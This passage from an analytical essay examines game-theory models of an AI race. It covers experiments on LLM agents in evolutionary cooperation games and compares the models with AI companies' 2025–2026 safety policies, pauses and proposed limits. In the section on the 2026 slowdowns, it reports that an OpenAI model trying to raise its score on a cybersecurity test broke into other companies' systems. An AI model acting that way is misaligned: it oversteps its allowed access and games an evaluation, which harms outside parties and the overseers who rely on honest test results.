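In all these experiments, each copy of a model chooses on its own and never adopts the strategy of a more successful player, so the results cannot test the Moran process or any other model of imitation. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), by Willis and colleagues, added imitation. They asked language models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, turned these into computer programs and let the programs compete in a Moran process.

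In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles. The process then ran 500 times for each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, starting with four players of each type. The aggressive type took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, compared with the third expected if payoffs made no difference.

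The earlier results on tit-for-tat would largely predict this, since each match lasted 1,000 rounds and long matches favour reciprocators. Errors weaken this advantage because they can set off retaliation. When each action had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, aggressive strategies took over more often than without errors in all 12 combinations, in 14 to 40 per cent of runs.

Imitation led to worse results in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), also by Willis and colleagues. The paper used three group dilemmas, including one about contributing to a common pool. When groups were large and players copied successful strategies, most players ended up with selfish ones. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying process or the population size explains the difference. The games may also matter, because a player in a pair can retaliate against only the one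 who defected, while a player who stops contributing to a pool hurts everyone in it.

These selection experiments show that a Moran process can be run on strategies written by language models. None of them includes a regulator or a race for a prize, and the method has not yet been applied to an AI race.

### Stand-ins for people and companies

Results for one language model are a poor guide to how another will play. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent in OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent in Google's. The 2025 results for GPT-4o and Mistral Large therefore describe only those two models.

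A model's behaviour also does not carry over reliably from one game to another. GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, yet it had the lowest average rate of unsafe play in the AI race. This may be because the race's actions are called Safe and Unsafe, and developers train their models to value safety. Human players might also react to these words, but probably less strongly.

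A language model that reproduces a theoretical prediction might have worked it out from the payoffs or might be repeating literature from its training data. Buscemi and colleagues argue that their game was too unusual for the models to have learned its solution. That argument is weaker for newer models, because both the paper by Alalawi and colleagues and the basic race model have been public for years. Changing the payoffs so that the published answer becomes wrong would help to show whether a model is working out its answer or repeating it.

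The evidence on whether language models can stand in for people is mixed. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, argue that they can. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reaches the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, the models did not distinguish between a fixed network and a well-mixed population, and they responded less than people do to others' actions. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in some that require coordination. This is a drawback when using models to study safety standards, which may benefit companies only if enough of them adopt the standards.

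A pilot with language models can be useful before a human study because it can expose ambiguous instructions, software errors or a payoff table that makes one option pointless. But it cannot reliably forecast the result. In the race experiment, at a risk of 10 per cent, the rate of unsafe play among people was 64 per cent, while a pilot would have predicted 12 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 100 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

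Language models can also help to check the logic of a theoretical model. For example, a capable language model playing the developer might have spotted that the permanent safe state listed by Alalawi and colleagues would not last. Such a check can show that the payoffs do not support the claimed outcome, as a few lines of arithmetic would, but not whether the payoffs describe the AI industry.

These experiments are weak evidence about companies. The prompt supplies the payoffs and the goal of maximising them, while a real company has to estimate its payoffs and choose its own goals. The language model also loses nothing if its choice turns out badly. Even a close match with human players would not make the evidence conclusive because, as Han and colleagues point out, similar behaviour can come from different ways of thinking.

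The experiments would be more directly relevant if companies or regulators left such decisions to AI agents, a possibility that Buscemi and colleagues raise. The language model would then be the decision-maker instead of a substitute for one. A useful test would have to use the same model version, instructions and information as those agents, because changing each of these has altered the results.

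## What the record of AI companies shows about the models' assumptions

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published safety policies, revised them, paused training and proposed joint limits. Most of the documents recording these actions come from the companies themselves, but they are dated, so they allow a rough check of the game-theory models' assumptions about developers.

### How many developers there are

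In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the White House meeting. Nvidia mainly sells chips, which leaves five American developers. Several Chinese laboratories also train advanced AI models, so there may be around ten developers worldwide, compared with the 100 used in most governance models.

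The next table shows how much this matters in the basic short race, at a disaster risk of 80 per cent and with the published β of 0.1. This risk is in the compliance zone, where no regulator should be needed.

| Developers who copy one another | Share of time the industry is safe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 100 | practically 100% |

The forecast could therefore change from mostly unsafe to even odds, depending on whether Chinese laboratories count as part of the population. That depends on whether American companies would copy them, which nobody has studied closely enough to estimate.

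The modellers had in mind a wider industry than the few companies that build the most capable general models. In *We used game theory to determine which AI projects should be regulated* (The Next Web, 2022), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts describe hundreds of AI races, for example to build marketing tools or military systems. A population of 100 is reasonable for companies that apply AI in many markets, but it describes those few companies poorly.

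### Whether companies copy success

The best-known case of a safety practice spreading began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

The apparent imitation of Anthropic by OpenAI and Google does not fit the Fermi rule, under which players mostly copy those who earn more. Both companies were much larger and more successful than Anthropic in 2023.

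Government action may also explain why the frameworks spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require them, and Anthropic believes that the voluntary policies helped shape these rules. If so, a practice can pass from one company into law and from there to other companies, without any of them comparing profits.

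Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a channel of influence between companies that is closer to what the models assume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In this case, rivals can see that Anthropic gained a recruit they wanted and can connect that gain to one practice. But Amodei is describing his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies.

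The signal may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices help with recruiting. A practice could then spread without being profitable. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's example encourages others to race as well as to take precautions. The basic model cannot represent this combination because its safe developers are always slow.

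Employees can also move several companies in the same direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing. If staff at both companies push for a slowdown, both may slow down without either copying the other.

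### What rivals can see

Imitation requires developers to know how well a rival's practice pays. Some company-wide results are public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row as it prepared to go public. But a company's total profit does not show what any one precaution contributed.

The costs of safety are only partly visible. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Rivals can estimate the cost of those employees but not the revenue their work will bring in. Amodei says, without giving amounts, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

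AI companies can learn more about their rivals' actions than about their payoffs. Anthropic's policy, for instance, now requires it to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with some passages removed. Such disclosure is more useful to Conditionally Safe (CS) developers, who need to know only a rival's last action, than to imitators, who need to know its payoff.

Even a company's actions can be hard to interpret. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered a safety pause in September 2026 while the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. An outsider could not easily tell whether such a pause came from caution or from a lack of computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee,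 told Fortune that slowdowns need to be predictable and verifiable. The pledge models avoid this problem by assuming that signatories notice every violation after one round.

Outside evaluators could make the assumption more realistic. Amodei has proposed that they work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has begun to admit them. They could confirm that a company had slowed down and still keep its technical secrets from competitors.

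### How fast practices change

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026. The three major versions appeared about 15 months apart, and the average gap across all nine was about four months.

These intervals give a rough idea of how long a takeover would last. Suppose that six developers review their practices as often as Anthropic does, and that each review is one step of the pairwise comparison process. A practice that spreads from one developer to all six takes an average of 60 steps to do so if payoffs make no difference, and 27 if the reviewing developer always copies a role model who uses the better practice.

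| Each developer reviews its practice | Payoffs make no difference | The better practice is always copied |
|---|---|---|
| every 15 months | 12 years | 5½ years |
| every 4 months | 3½ years | just over 1½ years |

The upper row is probably more realistic, because minor revisions are seldom a new strategy. By comparison, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The leader could change several times before a practice spread to every company.

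Part of the delay comes from the copying rule, in which a developer looks at one randomly chosen rival. A company that watched all its competitors and copied the best could switch at its next review, and the whole industry could follow within 15 months.

The basic model also assumes that developers keep one strategy for a whole race and copy one another only after collecting their payoffs. Real companies revise their policies before anyone has won the prize or suffered a disaster. They can compare interim results such as revenue, but these do not yet include most of the losses from taking risks, so copying the higher earner favours unsafe practice, as it would have in the race experiment with people.

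Nor is the rate of change constant, as most of the models assume. Four of Anthropic's nine versions appeared between April and July 2026.

### Companies that look ahead

In explaining its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened. It changed its policy because of losses it expected, whereas an imitator reacts to what rivals have already earned.

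Companies also bargain and try to change the rules that govern them. According to Siddiqui, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Amodei has outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. In the imitation models, an outside regulator sets the fines and rewards, and developers have no say in them.

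This influence is a reason to be wary of the companies' proposals. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slower pace when his company was winning. A company that is ahead may want rules that keep it there. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, the signatories will have helped to choose the standards that bind them and their smaller competitors.

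The models of foresighted firms described earlier fit this behaviour better. If rivals slow down in response to a convincing commitment, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict, a company has good reason to announce its precautions as prominently as Anthropic does.

### From a unilateral promise to a conditional one

The table compares what a developer would have done in four episodes in 2026 under three strategies: always acting safely, copying its rivals' last action, and offering safety only as part of an agreement.

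| Episode | Always safe | Conditionally safe | Safe only under a joint pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ends its unilateral commitment to pause (February) | keeps the commitment | keeps it until a rival is unsafe | replaces it with a joint one |
| OpenAI pauses training after an incident (summer) | takes precautions before any incident | pauses if a rival has | pauses only if others agree to |
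| Anthropic delays training (November) | delays whatever others do | delays if rivals have slowed down | delays only if others agree to |
| OpenAI proposes shared limits (November) | adopts the limits alone | adopts them after a rival does | proposes them and waits |

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model above a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, Semafor reports. In February 2026 it replaced this with one list of precautions it plans to take in any case and another it recommends to the whole industry. Some of the recommendations had previously been unilateral commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

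Under the new policy, Anthropic also intends to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This commitment is close to the conditional pledge of Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, which is harder to exploit than unconditional safety, so the policy changed in the direction favoured in their model.

However, the model does not explain the timing, since Anthropic had not yet lost anything because of its promise. The company's other reasons are that its tests could not settle whether models had passed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to build some of the planned safeguards. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that protecting AI models against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Critics could also give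 a simpler reason, that a promise to pause is bad for business.

Anthropic still takes some cheaper precautions unconditionally. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the cost was reasonable and plans to maintain or improve these safeguards regardless of what other developers do. A model that assigns one strategy to each developer cannot capture this behavior, because the company is unconditionally safe where safety is affordable and conditionally safe where it is expensive.

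The episode also makes it harder to count how many promises companies keep. Anthropic changed its policy before reaching the levels at which the most demanding safeguards would have applied, so it technically did not break that part of its promise, but that part never restrained it either. A count based only on the commitments in force would miss the change.

Conversely, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles the retaliation of a CS developer, although OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than its rival. Both companies make part of their safety depend on what others do, which is a reason to prefer models with conditional strategies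 to those that allow only Always Safe and Always Unsafe.

Axios describes the slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma, but Anthropic says it would be stricter if others were. If Anthropic is sincere, the game is a stag hunt, like the basic short race in the upper part of the dilemma zone.

### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI model that was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said that this forced OpenAI to pause its training. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that on 18 August the company was holding back frontier training and moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical"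 level of hacking ability.

None of the three strategies in the table explains this pause. OpenAI reacted to its own bad experience, as in aspiration learning. Unlike a disaster in the race model, the incident harmed outsiders and left OpenAI with its earnings and a chance to change course. By 11 September, the company had released Astra. Companies may learn more from near misses of this kind than from disasters, but the basic model leaves near misses out, since a developer either loses everything or is unaffected.

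Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace by 2 September. A CS developer would have done the same, because OpenAI had slowed down first. But the dates alone don't show whether Anthropic was responding to OpenAI, or whether both companies were reacting to the same incident or to pressure from employees who had signed the same kind of letter.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident or suspected incident caused the delay, and that six weeks is very substantial in such a close race.

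No agreement required the delay, which counts against the idea that Anthropic acts safely only under a joint pledge. The delay fits unconditional safety, and also conditional safety if OpenAI's slowdown in the summer counts as the rival's last action. Another possible explanation is that a company in the lead can lose six weeks without much harm, and that a reputation for caution helps it with recruits, customers and lawmakers.

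In February, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally, but nine months later it unilaterally delayed training. A company can therefore act more cautiously after promising less. In the pledge models, a developer that refuses to sign may still be safe, but its strategy fixes its behaviour. A real company, however, can keep its freedom to race and decide case by case whether to use it.

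On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to AI capabilities, with safeguards required before each increase, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This was hardly a reply to Anthropic's delay, since Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, had reported a similar proposal by Jakub Pachocki a week earlier.

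Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common standard. An agreed measurement would make violations easier to detect if companies reported it honestly. But the proposal is weaker evidence of caution than the delay, because OpenAI gives up nothing until others accept it, and a company that has fallen behind would benefit from a limit on the leader.

Anthropic has also suggested a joint pause, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company thinks all the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not believe the call was genuine. An account by Fudan University describes the plan as a synchronised halt in several countries.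 Every important laboratory would be able to veto such a pledge, which is a weakness of any pledge that requires unanimity.

### Where a real race would lie

Han and colleagues could reply that they never meant to describe particular companies. They offer their model as a baseline for thinking about regulation because there is "no easy access to data describing this AI race". They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used. A regulator who waits for good data may therefore act too late. Until such data exist, regulators can at least use a model to see which outcomes are possible under which conditions.

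This is a fair defence of the model as an aid to reasoning, but the modellers have also given regulators practical advice. Their 2022 article recommends finding out how long each race will last, regulating the "sprints" first and treating the "marathons" more lightly. To follow this advice, a regulator has to measure the speed advantage, the prize and the risk.

The six-week delay allows a rough first estimate of the speed advantage. If a less careful company takes a year to develop a new generation of models and a careful one takes six weeks longer, the less careful company is 1.12 times as fast. Other precautions probably increase this advantage. The next table shows the dilemma zone given by the basic formulas for a large population. Its last column assumes that a disaster does nine times as much harm to outsiders as to the developer.

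| Time for one generation without the delay | Speed advantage | Dilemma zone (disaster risk) | Lower edge if outsiders are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.23 | 0.19 to 0.73 | 0.02 |
| One year | 1.12 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.01 |

The prize is harder to estimate. Karpf mentions that Anthropic has advertised a possible market of $30 trillion. If the winner of a ten-year race earned all of that, the prize would be worth $250 billion a month, far more than any AI developer earns now, so the race would count as short. If the winner earned only 1 per cent of it, the prize would be worth $2.5 billion a month. A leading developer could plausibly earn that much already, so the race would be neither short nor long. The classification depends on the winner's share of the market, which nobody knows.

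Disaster risk is the hardest of the three to measure. Anthropic cannot say with confidence how dangerous its own models are. Its announcement of the new policy explains that the models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. The game-theoretic model needs a figure that is even harder to estimate, the probability that a careless developer will lose everything it has earned.

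A rough estimate of the disaster risk is enough to make the case for regulation. With the speed advantages in the table, any risk from about 20 to 70 per cent justifies regulating, and if outsiders bear most of the harm, so does a risk of only a few per cent. Leaving a race alone is much harder to justify, because a regulator would have to establish that the risk was very low or that few outsiders would suffer. Nobody has established either of these for the frontier companies.

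In their 2026 review of social physics, Han and colleagues call for better methods of linking models to real-world data. They propose using experiments and field data to calibrate models of mixed groups of humans and AI systems. For AI development and regulation, however, they list only models, policy scenarios, experiments and simulations with language models, not field data. AI companies' policy revisions, pauses and delays with known dates are field data, but there are so few companies and events that any estimate of β from them would be very uncertain.
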